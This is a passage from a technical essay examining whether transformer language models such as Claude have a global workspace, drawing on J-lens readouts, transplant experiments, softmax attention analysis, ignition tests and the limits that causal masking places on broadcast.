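Suppose that one group of heads delivers "give the opposite" and a different group delivers "tall". The network needs both to arrive at "short", because something in it has to respond to "tall" differently when the task is to give opposites than when it is, say, to translate into French. By the test of co-access, the two contents then belong together, since at least one consumer uses them jointly. The function-vector case looks like two simultaneous broadcasts with separate contents, but workspaces should not be counted by their delivery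 routes, because two groups of heads can carry entirely different things and still supply one workspace.

### Disjoint contents and disjoint consumers

Separate broadcasts would require two groups of heads that send different contents to different consumers. The token and concept induction heads seem to carry different contents, but Feucht and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether those contents go to different consumers. The inhibition heads come closer to meeting both conditions, since they send very specific content that mover heads are known to use.

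Researchers could test for both conditions by disabling each group in turn and then both together, while recording every later neuron and head at the receiving position. Let $f_{AB}$ be a component's output when both groups are running, $f_A$ and $f_B$ its output when only one is, and $f_0$ its output when neither is. If the groups make separate broadcasts, each component should respond to at most one of them, and for all components

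$$f_{AB} - f_A - f_B + f_0 \approx 0.$$

If the groups contribute to one summed broadcast, many components should respond to both groups, and this quantity should be large for some of those components. The equality is approximate ($\approx$) because rescaling the stream makes each content depend slightly on the size of the others.

The number of workspaces could change from layer to layer. Components that read different contents in layer 45 write their results to the same residual stream, where a neuron in layer 60 can combine them. Two broadcasts could therefore be separate at first and become one workspace in a later layer. They could also remain separate until the final prediction, where the unembedding matrix just adds their effects on each token's score.

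J-space content seems more likely to have shared readers than separate ones, because so many MLP neurons in the workspace layers are set up to read it. Narrow signals such as "avoid the first name" are more likely to have their own channels with few readers. A transformer could then have one widely read broadcast, with several heads each supplying part of it, alongside many private connections between particular heads. Baars's theory allows such connections, since specialised processes can exchange information outside the workspace, but they would not count as broadcasts.

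## The view that there are accessible representations but no workspace

The remaining answer is that a transformer has no workspace. Claude can report "spider", reason from it and use it to answer different questions, but on this view nothing unites the representations it can use in these ways. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think the Claude study leaves this view open, though they do not defend it, and their commentary sets out what it would take to reject it.

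### A set, a stream and a workspace

The weakest claim they consider is that some language models have a *privileged set* of representations that the model can report, hold in mind on request and reason with. The set need not be unified. Each representation could be accessible through its own mechanism, and the representations might be no more connected to each other than left-handed people are.

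A *privileged stream* is a set of representations in which what enters next depends on what is already there. This dependence would let the stream maintain a coherent picture of the situation and let one thought follow from another. Its members would also affect the rest of the network through shared mechanisms. A *GWT workspace* is a privileged stream that also fits global workspace theory (GWT) by connecting specialised modules and sending the same contents to all of them.

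A privileged set can be divided in any way, so it has no natural number of parts. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a transformer has one workspace or many only if its accessible representations form at least one stream.

Butlin and his co-authors accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, because J-lens vectors turned out to matter for reasoning and flexible use as well as for speech.

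They see signs of a stream but are not convinced. J-space seems to hold only a few unrelated contents, which suggests that contents compete for space, but the J-lens may miss contents that have no token of their own. In Claude's mental arithmetic, 21 leads to 42 and 42 to 49, so earlier contents shape later ones. But this only shows one content leading to the next, whereas in a unified stream everything present could influence what enters. The broadcast heads are the kind of shared mechanism a stream would need, but each may carry only fragments of J-space. Much of a stream's unity would also lie in how contents enter J-space, which nobody yet knows.

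J-space is also only a stand-in for what they call the W-space, the representations that act as a workspace, if any do. The W-space might represent a dog differently depending on whether it acts or is acted on, while the J-lens would show "dog" in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model binds them. J-space could therefore look like a loose collection because the lens discards the structure that unites it. This makes the J-lens a poor source of evidence for or against a stream.

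The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. He argues that global workspace theory, stripped to its bare minimum, is only a theory of reportability, which is scientifically trivial. This objection would be decisive if the only evidence for a workspace in Claude were that its contents can be verbalized. But the researchers also tested reasoning by swapping unspoken steps such as "spider", so the objection applies more to how they found J-space than to what they learned about it.

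### What a broadcast would have to reach

In the traditional theory, a broadcast only has to reach every module to be global, even if it doesn't directly affect every computation inside those modules. For example, a person's thoughts may not directly affect how cells in the visual system detect an edge, but the visual system as a whole still receives the workspace's contents.

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules in Claude. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they connect with each other. In that case, it is unclear what the broadcast would have to reach to count as global.

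Claude keeps a running count of the characters in a line, but swapping numbers in J-space did not move the line breaks, so the circuit that places them apparently does not read those numbers. The broadcast could still be global if this circuit belongs to a larger module that does receive J-space contents, but if the circuit is a module of its own, the broadcast does not reach it. Without a principled way to draw module boundaries, there is no reason to prefer either description.

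The absence of modules also makes it less clear what a workspace would be for. In Baars's theory, the workspace lets specialists that work in isolation share their results. Circuits that already read from and write to one residual stream may not need a workspace for this.

This argument is compatible with Claude broadcasting some content. Many MLP neurons seem to be set up to read J-space content, so it is fair to call that content "widely read". "Global" is harder to justify because it implies a complete list of recipients, which nobody has.

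Butlin and his co-authors nevertheless say that the findings are enough to justify the term "global workspace". They think many of the theory's architectural requirements may be peculiar to humans, and they are not greatly concerned about whether language models meet every one. But they say the term now covers something meaningfully different from what the earlier literature described.

### The residual stream before and after the Claude study

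In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers reported a common observation that standard language models do not seem to have a global workspace. He added that an AI system might not need a limited-capacity workspace to be conscious. In the same year, Butlin, Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against indicators of consciousness drawn from several theories. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they thought existing methods could probably produce most of the indicators, but no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness.

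The residual stream was the obvious candidate for a workspace. Attention heads compress information into subspaces of the stream that later layers can read, although *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that they can read it only within a forward pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the case for the whole stream was weak because it is not a clear bottleneck and because nothing broadcasts its contents back to the modules. The second problem follows from the 2023 list of indicators, under which broadcasting to all modules requires recurrence, a path by which later results can re-enter earlier processing.

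J-space is some evidence of a bottleneck, because it is a small part of the stream and seems to have limited capacity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, calls the Claude result a partial answer to the worry about the bottleneck. It also points out that the result concerns a single forward pass and so does not establish recurrence.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that the forward pass has no recurrent loops. They reply that depth can do the same work for a limited number of steps. Suppose that a recurrent network updates its state $s$ with the same function $g$ at every step, so that after $K$ steps

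$$s_K = \underbrace{g(g(\cdots g}_{K\ \text{times}}(s_0)\cdots)).$$

A feedforward network with $K$ layers that each compute $g$ gives exactly the same result as a recurrent network that applies $g$ for $K$ steps. The feedforward network's layers can also differ from each other, so it can compute everything the recurrent network can in $K$ steps, and more.

This is right about what a network can compute, but a broadcast reaches different components in a transformer than in a loop. In a loop, the component that produced "spider" can receive it back, together with what other components have made of it, whereas in a transformer only later components can receive it. If a component in layer 60 does the same job as one in layer 45, the network has in effect unrolled the loop, and nothing is missing. If no later component does that job, the broadcast cannot reach the process that would have used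 it. The experiments on Claude do not measure how often its components are duplicated in later layers.

The researchers reply more broadly that the functions of a workspace can emerge without the brain's architecture. A model that must chain steps of reasoning benefits from writing each result once, in a format that many circuits can read. Training may therefore produce such a format even in a network without separate modules or loops. Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space has many of the workspace's functional properties but only some of its architectural ones, and they do not know whether the architectural difference affects any of the theory's functional predictions.

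If they are right, the lack of brain-like architecture is a poor reason to deny that Claude has a workspace. But their reply does not show that a privileged set of representations amounts to a stream, because each representation in the set can be reportable and useful for reasoning without having much to do with the others.

### Nanda's cognitive space

Nanda makes a more modest claim, that models have a "cognitive space" in which they store intermediate results during a forward pass. He argues that we should expect this in any model that can do several steps of reasoning in one pass. For instance, the natural way to work out $(3+4)\times 2$ is to compute seven first, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, so the stream has to contain seven at some point.

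His case for shared directions applies only to concepts that many circuits write and read. If only one circuit produces a result and only one reads it, the two may use a private code. A cognitive space would then contain mostly results that have many uses.

This also suggests why the directions resemble words. A common use of a concept is to say it, so training often pushes the concept's direction slightly towards the direction that produces the corresponding word. Nanda guesses that these small pushes add up over many examples, while pushes in other directions cancel out. A lens based on the model's output would then find the cognitive space even if the model had no workspace.

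One of the examples that persuaded Nanda is a prompt in which Claude has to answer A or B. Claude works out whether the user is happy or sad, and uses that to decide whether to repeat or switch. This decision is already represented at the full stop that ends the user's message, and Claude settles on a letter only afterwards. Nanda sees no good reason for a model to represent the decision at a full stop if it is only predicting the next token.

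A cognitive space needs a shared format and results that later circuits can reuse. It doesn't need a bottleneck or competition, and one content need not affect whether another enters, so the idea is compatible with a privileged set that never forms a stream. The idea explains the swaps on two-step questions well, but it is less helpful for the lists of 80 words, because nothing in Nanda's argument implies that the readout at a comma should include only about six unrelated words.

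### Testing whether a broadcast does any work

A network can have modules, a bottleneck and a broadcast and still not compute the way the theory describes. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) demonstrated this with small networks in which they could trace every route information takes.

Their main network, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about small worlds of people, objects and places. One module can read only the records of who holds which object, and another only the records of where each person is. Two further modules have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The network runs four rounds for each token of its answer. In every round each module writes a message, and all the modules then receive the same mixture,

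$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi_e^r\, p_e^r ,$$

where $p_e^r$ is the message of module $e$ in round $r$ and $\pi_e^r$ is the weight it wins in the competition. The broadcast $b$ is the only link between modules. The part of the network that produces the answer cannot read it directly.

To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs information about who is holding it. Four versions of AFGW answered 98% of such questions correctly. Switching off the broadcast lowered accuracy on these questions by 69–78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one module's records.

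So the modules need the broadcast, but this does not show how they use it. The first module might send the holder's name, which the location module then looks up in its own records. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is the kind of use the theory describes. Or the message might already contain the answer, and the location module might only pass it on, which they call relay.

To tell these apart, they transplanted a message from one run of the network into another. In the receiving run, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor run, the football is with Bill in the kitchen. After the transplant, an answer of "room" would mean that the network did not use the message, and "kitchen" would mean that it passed on the donor's answer. "Hospital" would mean that the location module took Bill's name from the message and looked up his location in its own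 records. This last answer, which He and Wu call the hybrid answer, is a clear case of joint use because it depends on both the message and the receiver's memory.

AFGW gave the hybrid answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without a transplant. To check the method, He and Wu also built networks that by design had to relay and others that had to recombine, and the test correctly identified which kind each was in all 4,096 cases.

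The message works by changing what the location module looks up in memory. When they left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they installed only the altered queries, the network gave the same answer as after the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases.

Another version had three receivers, which had information about people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message made all three give their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it. This is direct evidence, which the France swaps in Claude could not provide, that one message can serve several consumers in the same run.

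Training can lead the same architecture to use its broadcast differently. He and Wu trained two networks in which the sending module could read all the records. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. They tested both networks with intact records on the same 512 questions.

| Result, out of 512 | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
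|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the broadcast off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer when it differs from the hybrid | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer when it differs from the donor's | 0 | 512 |

In the ordinary transplant, the two runs differ only in who holds the object, so a network would give the same answer whether it relays or recombines. To tell the network that relays from the one that recombines, researchers need a donor for which the two would give different answers.

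Another design would have passed a check for modules, a bottleneck and a broadcast, but it barely used the broadcast. One module could read all the records, and the part that produced the answer could read the workspace directly. Replacing the broadcast that the modules received with one from a different question changed none of 2,048 answers.

### Applying the tests to language models

A J-lens readout of "spider" shows that the word is present in a readable form, but not that anything reads it. In Claude, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer, so the model does not ignore this content. The depth at which the swap worked also counts against the idea that "spider" merely relays a finished answer. The swaps do not identify which components read the word, however. He and Wu say their tests of content and of reading could apply to workspaces like J-space once researchers have identified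 such consumers.

Their results are also a reason for caution about deletion experiments. They gave two networks a second route between the modules and switched off the workspace in half of the training examples. When they switched it off after training, the networks lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But transplanting a message moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 when they added noise of the same size. The networks therefore used the workspace when it was on, even though they did almost as well without it. Claude may likewise use its J-space contents, when they are available, in some of the tasks that it still performs well without them.

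He and Wu also tried the method on an ordinary transformer, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model first named the owner of an object, then in a later turn looked up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the vector at the name's position from another run raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant changed the answer, restoring the original attention weights at the answer's position brought back the old answer, and installing only the new weights reproduced the changed one. The transplanted vector therefore acted mainly by directing attention to a different row of the table.

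This experiment involved a name the model had already written and one place where the model used it. Repeating the experiment with an unspoken J-space content and several readers would show whether that content is broadcast. Evidence for a stream would also require showing that contents as different as a country, an animal and a planned rhyme act through some of the same readers. If each kind of content had its own readers, every kind could pass He and Wu's tests even though Claude had only a privileged set.

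## Whether softmax attention is a competition for entry

In global workspace theory, contents compete to enter the workspace, and other processes cannot use the ones that lose. An attention head also makes positions compete, because its attention weights must add up to one. If the two kinds of competition were the same, every transformer would have the theory's selection mechanism built in.

When a head at position $i$ matches its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of position $j$, the score is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the query. The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

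$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

In "Maria fed the dog because it was", suppose that one head's query at "it" gives "dog" a score of 2, "Maria" 1 and "fed" 0, and that the other positions score too low to matter. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score of "Maria" rises to 2, "Maria" and "dog" get 0.47 each, and "fed" drops to 0.06 although its own score has not changed. In general, raising the score of position $k$ lowers the weight of any other position $j$ at the rate

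$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = -A_{ij}A_{ik}.$$

So the positions compete, but the result is a mixture rather than a single winner. The position with the largest weight may not contribute the most. If the value vector at "fed" were ten times as long as the one at "dog", "fed" would add more to the mixture despite its smaller weight. The weights also have to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, which is one reason attention sinks exist.

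Training can make the competition much more one-sided. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, "dog" would get more than 99.99% of the weight, and the head would in effect attend to only one position. This result would still apply only to one query in one head.

### Many contests at once

Suppose the same head's query at "was" ranks the three positions in reverse, with scores of 0 for "dog", 1 for "Maria" and 2 for "fed". Then "fed" gets a weight of 0.67 and "dog" gets 0.09. Over the two queries, "dog" and "fed" receive equal total weight, so neither wins overall. The softmax makes the weights for each query add up to one, but it doesn't limit the total weight a position receives across queries, so a position could get the most weight for every query or for none.

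One query's result does not affect another's in the same layer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows this for text generation, where the formula for a head's output at the current token contains the keys and values of all the tokens so far, but only the current token's query. If "it" attends strongly to "dog", that can affect "was" only from the next layer on.

At "was", one head can also put most of its weight on "dog" while another in the same layer puts most of its weight on "fed". The layer adds both outputs to the same stream, so information from both tokens reaches that position. For this seven-token sentence, the small version of GPT-2 runs 1,008 separate contests, one for each head at each position. In the 144 contests at the first position, the only candidate is the first token itself.

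### Moving a content and admitting it

Attention selects which contents to copy, and copying leaves the original in place. If "fed" receives little attention from "it", the keys and values at "fed" stay in the cache, so another head, a later layer or a later token can still retrieve them. Losing the competition for a workspace has wider consequences. Viewers who miss the gorilla in the film cannot describe it, remember it later or wonder why it was there, because the information did not reach the processes needed to do any of these things.

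A transformer could still have a second step that selects which of the information delivered by attention enters a limited store. J-space is the obvious store to examine. Gurnee and colleagues found that information can be present and in use in a stream without being in J-space.

In one experiment, Claude read the same passage after one of two questions. When Claude was asked for the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readout. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Only the question changed, so it must have caused the difference.

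Another experiment separated the two kinds of presence more directly. When Claude read JavaScript with the instruction to imagine that it was Python, the J-lens showed "python". The instruction barely affected a second measure, which tracked how closely the activations resembled those for real Python code, with the J-space part removed. The researchers repeated the test with verb tense, parts of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each kind of property. Instructions typically raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the second measure by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the second measure by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected the second measure for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

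Content that arrives in a stream therefore does not automatically enter J-space, and what determines whether it enters is still unknown. Attention probably contributes, since information about the question can reach the positions in the passage only through attention heads. But a head could deliver that information while the MLPs determine which contents become verbalizable, in which case the softmax would not be the point of entry.

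### Networks with a shared contest

Some researchers have designed systems in which contents do compete for a store that every process reads. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of global workspace theory by Lenore and Manuel Blum, each processor submits a short message with a score. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, the messages then meet in pairs, and those with higher scores are more likely to advance. The last message left enters a store that holds only one message, and all the processors receive it. The numbers 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 could be three messages' chances of winning such a contest, but in an attention head they are the proportions of a mixture that only one position receives.

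Goyal and colleagues (2022) brought a shared store into transformers in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They added a few memory slots to the network. Its specialists, which in a transformer are the token positions, first compete to write to the slots, and then all of them read from the slots. If the rows of $R$ are the specialists' vectors and the rows of $M$ are the slots, the two steps are roughly

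$$M' = \text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{MW_Q\,(RW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) RW_V,$$

$$R' = R + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{RW'_Q\,(M'W'_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) M'W'_V .$$

The subscript $k$ means that each slot keeps only its $k$ highest-scoring specialists and gives the others no weight. If $k=2$ and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

Both steps use a softmax, as ordinary attention does, but the queries in the first step come from the slots. In pairwise attention, each of a thousand positions has its own query and receives its own mixture. With eight slots, the first step produces eight results however long the text is, and the positions can read only those results in the second step. A specialist that loses at every slot passes nothing to the other specialists in that round. Each slot has its own softmax, so several contents can win, but every position has access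 to the same winners. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* notes that the design improved performance on visual reasoning tasks.

The Associative Transformer, a later network for images, limits entry more tightly. When it processes small photographs, a bottleneck admits 512 image patches from a pool of 32,768, and the network uses them to update 32 memory slots. All the patches then retrieve information from those slots. A penalty during training discourages the network from admitting the same patches every time. The pool combines patches from 512 photographs, so a patch from one photograph can be excluded in favour of a patch from another. This competition extends beyond a single input, whereas a softmax competition in a language model is much narrower.

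The trained network may not depend heavily on this competition for the slots. When its designers switched the competition off and let the patches read what the slots had learned in training, accuracy on one set of photographs fell only from 84.59% to 84.50%, and accuracy on questions about relations between shapes fell from 76.82% to 75.17%.

Fountas and colleagues added an explicit workspace to trained language models. Their Global Key-Value Workspace selects components of the key-value cache, writes them to a common store and sends the result back to all the components. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports that this improved reasoning, and that selecting fewer components kept much of the benefit with less computation. An ordinary transformer has no such step, so if it narrows its contents down to a few that everything can use, it must have learned to do so in training.

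### A word halfway between two countries

Ignition would be a sign that it has learned something of this kind. To look for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues created words that were partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each, and recorded the stream at the mixed word. Writing $h_\alpha$ for the vector at some layer, they measured how far it had moved from the pure $B$ case towards the pure $A$ case:

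$$p = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert^2}.$$

This share is 0 when the word is entirely country $B$ and 1 when it is entirely country $A$.

In the early layers, $p$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold. The increase in $\alpha$ needed to take $p$ from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so the change from smooth to sharp was gradual. The J-space part of the vector had a somewhat narrower transition than the rest and reached its narrowest point earlier.

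They then looked at the mixtures that were most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the vector lay about halfway between the countries in most trials. Around the middle of the network, the J-space part was near one country or the other in most trials, while much of the rest was still in between. Somewhat deeper, the rest was also near one or the other.

Ordinary layers can produce this pattern without a loop. Suppose that each layer changed a share $p$ into

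$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Over four layers, a share of 0.55 would rise to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and then 0.96, while a share of 0.45 would fall to 0.04. Claude's layers don't follow this exact rule, but it shows how repeated processing can turn a slight advantage into almost the whole share.

The split between trials differs from the one in human experiments, where an identical stimulus can have either outcome. Claude's layers should compute the same vectors from the same input, so the split must come from differences in the sentences and the pairs of countries.

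The experiment also provides little evidence about softmax competition, because both countries were in one vector. A head gives a single weight to the whole position, so it cannot give 0.67 to one country and 0.24 to the other. The MLPs probably did much of the sharpening, perhaps helped by heads that fetched different context depending on which country was slightly ahead.

Sharp boundaries may also be common in transformers. Janiak and colleagues found that representations in middle layers stay stable as the input changes gradually, and then switch abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues cite this as a parallel to ignition, but it could equally be a general property of deep networks with no special connection to a workspace.

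### How suddenly information appears

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) compared the sharpness of such transitions in twelve open models. Nine were standard transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. One, Huginn, applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and two were versions of Mamba, a state-space model without attention.

The study used seven tests of linguistic information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and masked between none and all of the input tokens. At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to extract the information from the vector at the last token, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to its accuracy:

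$$\text{Acc}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and the steepness $\beta$ is the Ignition Index. The index averaged 130.0 for the standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba. A control on eleven of the models used shuffled labels, which left the classifiers nothing real to find. The average was 11.8 with shuffled labels and 113.1 with the true ones, so the index responds to information in the models.

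The size of the numbers is hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the rise from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/\beta$ layers. The larger Mamba model's average index of 79 would therefore mean a jump within a small fraction of one layer, yet the study describes its curves as nearly straight lines. Extreme fits probably dominate the averages, since 23% of the fits reached the maximum value of 300. Without those fits, transformers still average higher than Mamba, at 77.2 against 36.4. The smaller Mamba, however, scored 111, above the smallest GPT-2 at 105.

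More fundamentally, the index measures how suddenly information appears from one layer to the next, while ignition concerns how the response depends on the strength of the stimulus. A network could compute whether a sentence is grammatical within a single layer, and so have a high index, even if its response grew smoothly as more of the sentence became visible. Rahbar predicted that stronger signals would produce sharper transitions, but several models had their highest scores when much of the input was masked. Larger models did not consistently show sharper transitions either.

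Recurrence had a mixed effect. Huginn averaged 111.0 across its depth, below the standard transformers, but 234.8 when Rahbar measured the rise over repetitions of its recurrent block. All the measurements came from the last token of each input, so they don't show how contents at different positions affect each other.

### Questions about a picture

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (November 2026), Huang and Wang tested selection more directly, using models that read both images and text. For each of 100 photographs, they picked three visible objects and wrote a question about each, identifying it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. They then applied a version of the J-lens to Qwen3-VL-8B just before it answered, and compared how highly the three objects' names ranked.

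Their measure, selective sensitivity, counts a layer as successful on a photograph only if the right name ranks above the other two for each of the three questions. If the question made no difference, the same name would come first every time and the layer would fail on every photograph. Random rankings would succeed on about $(1/3)^3$, or 4%, of photographs.

Selective sensitivity was close to zero in the early layers of the language part of the network and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as its workspace. The rise was much smaller when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions cannot explain most of the rise. Huang and Wang found the same pattern in nine models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. In the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models selected more reliably.

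The selection affected more than the answer. One picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the object on the left made both "cup" and "blue" easier to read, although it did not ask about colour. When the model was told to ignore the book and name the other object, "book" was harder to read than under a direct question, though the model answered "cup" both times.

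These results fit the theory's requirement that selection depend on the current task, but they are weaker evidence of competition for a single store. A ranking always puts one name first, even when all three objects are strongly represented. The researchers also ran each question separately and read each run at one position. If the picture comes before the question, causal masking keeps the streams at the image positions the same whichever object the question asks about. The unselected objects would then remain available there, and the final position would just have retrieved one of them.

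Huang and Wang also followed selection during training. They connected an image encoder to a Gemma language model and trained only the connection. For the picture of the cup and the book, both names soon became easier to read, but "book" was ahead whichever object the question asked about. The questions began to make a clear difference after 1,000 training steps, and later each one favoured the object it asked about. The language model had softmax attention from the start and its weights never changed, so in this single example softmax alone was not enough for the question to control the selection. The connection also had to convert the image into a form that the model's existing queries and keys could distinguish.

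### Rivals at different positions

A sharp switch to one content at one position does not rule out an equally sharp switch to a competing content at the next. For example, a model could represent only the first content at "it" and only the second at "was". Evidence of competition across the whole context would have to come from competing contents that originate at different positions.

Dehaene and colleagues' 2003 simulation of the neuronal workspace included a comparable case. As Huang and Wang describe it, the model received two visual targets in quick succession, and the first could prevent the second from triggering ignition. The simulation predicted that people would tend either to see the second target clearly or to miss it, and their visibility ratings did have two separate peaks.

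For a language model, the two targets could be sentences in the same passage, one implying France and the other China, with neither country named. Researchers would first adjust the sentences until, when each is presented alone, the two countries are equally prominent in later J-lens readouts and equally likely to be reported. They would then present both sentences, follow them with neutral text, and record which country is more prominent at each later position. Causal masking lets the first sentence affect how the model processes the second but not the reverse, so researchers would have to test each pair in both orders.

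If the competition is local, some later positions should favour France and others China, and the model should correctly answer a question about each country in the same run. If there is one competition for the whole context, every later position should favour the same country, and the other should be hard to use even where a question requires it. In that case, deleting the favoured country from J-space early enough should let the other replace it at all those positions.

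Agreement between positions would not be sufficient evidence of a single contest, since their contexts would be almost identical. Researchers could get a clearer answer by keeping the evidence for China fixed and strengthening the evidence for France in small steps. If there is one contest, every later position should switch from China to France at the same strength, whereas many local contests should make positions switch at different strengths, with some favouring France while others still favour China.

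In the closest existing experiment, Claude was told to keep citrus fruits and the answer to a calculation in mind while copying a sentence. Representations of the two appeared at different tokens of the sentence, which is consistent with a separate competition at each token. But because Claude was told to keep both in mind, the experiment did not test what happens when two contents compete and the task favours neither.

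## Who receives what under causal masking, and whether the last position is special

In global workspace theory, a broadcast goes out to every module. Causal masking rules this out for token positions, because information at one position can only reach later ones. Only the last position can receive information from all the others. The model also computes its next token there, so it is a natural candidate for the place where a transformer brings information together.

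### Five positions and twenty pairs

The first five words of the example, "Maria fed the dog because", give 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of a sender and a different receiver. Causal masking lets information pass only in the ten pairs where the receiver comes after the sender.

| Position | Others it can read | Others that can read it | Pairs it can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Maria" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
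| 2, "fed" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, "the" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, "dog" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, "because" | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In a text of $n$ tokens, position $i$ can read the $i-1$ earlier positions, and the $n-i$ later positions can read it. These numbers add up to $n-1$, so the more positions can read a given position, the fewer it can read itself. In the five-word example, four other positions can read the stream at "Maria", which depends only on that first word, and no other position can read the stream at "because", which can draw on all five words.

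A workspace has to collect information from many processes and send it out to many. The last column of the table therefore counts the pairs that position $i$ can connect by taking information from one position and passing it to another, which is $(i-1)(n-i)$. A true hub among five positions would connect all 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of the other four, but under causal masking no position connects more than four. In a long text, the middle position connects the most pairs, about a quarter of the total.

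These numbers describe what the mask permits, and the attention heads may use much less. In an encoder, which is a transformer without the mask, all 20 pairs are open.

### The limit set by depth

Masking is only one of two restrictions. Gurnee and colleagues note that attention can retrieve any representation from earlier in the context, provided that the model computed it at an earlier layer. Suppose that a model has $L$ layers and that an MLP in layer $\ell$ writes something new into the stream at position $i$. The number of later opportunities to read it at other positions, counting each layer at each position once, is

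$$(n-i)(L-\ell).$$

In a model with 96 layers, a content that forms at "Maria" in layer 10 has 344 opportunities to be read at later positions (4 positions × 86 layers). If it forms in layer 90, it has 24, and if it forms in layer 96, it has none. Contents at "because" can't be read at other positions, but higher layers at "because" can still use them.

Content that forms at the start of Claude's workspace band can reach roughly 62% of the layers at later positions, while content that forms at the end can reach only 8%. The heads that specialise in relaying J-space content widen this gap. They are concentrated in the first half of the band, so most of them are too early in the network to relay content that first enters J-space at layer 80.

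The model can get around this limit only by outputting the content as a token and processing that token from the first layer.

### Two-hop questions

The depth limit should make it hard for a model to use the same kind of knowledge twice. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it must first retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined where and when six open models carried out these two steps. They excluded any question that a model could still answer with one of its parts removed, as in "The spouse of the performer is", because answering it correctly would not require both steps.

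To find out what a vector represented, they inserted it into a second prompt that made the model name and describe an entity, then checked whether the description was of John Lennon or Yoko Ono. The table shows how often this worked on questions the model answered correctly, and the average layer at which it first worked.

| Model | Layers | First answer, at "Imagine" | Second answer, at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
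| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |

The models tend to work out the first answer at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the second answer later, at the last position. Attention-knockout experiments, which block chosen connections between positions, helped confirm that information passes from the end of the phrase to the last position, mostly in the middle layers.

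Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail on such questions when the first answer appears only after the layers that store the second fact. The timing only modestly supports this. On failed questions, the first answer appeared later in four of the six models, for instance at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in the other two.

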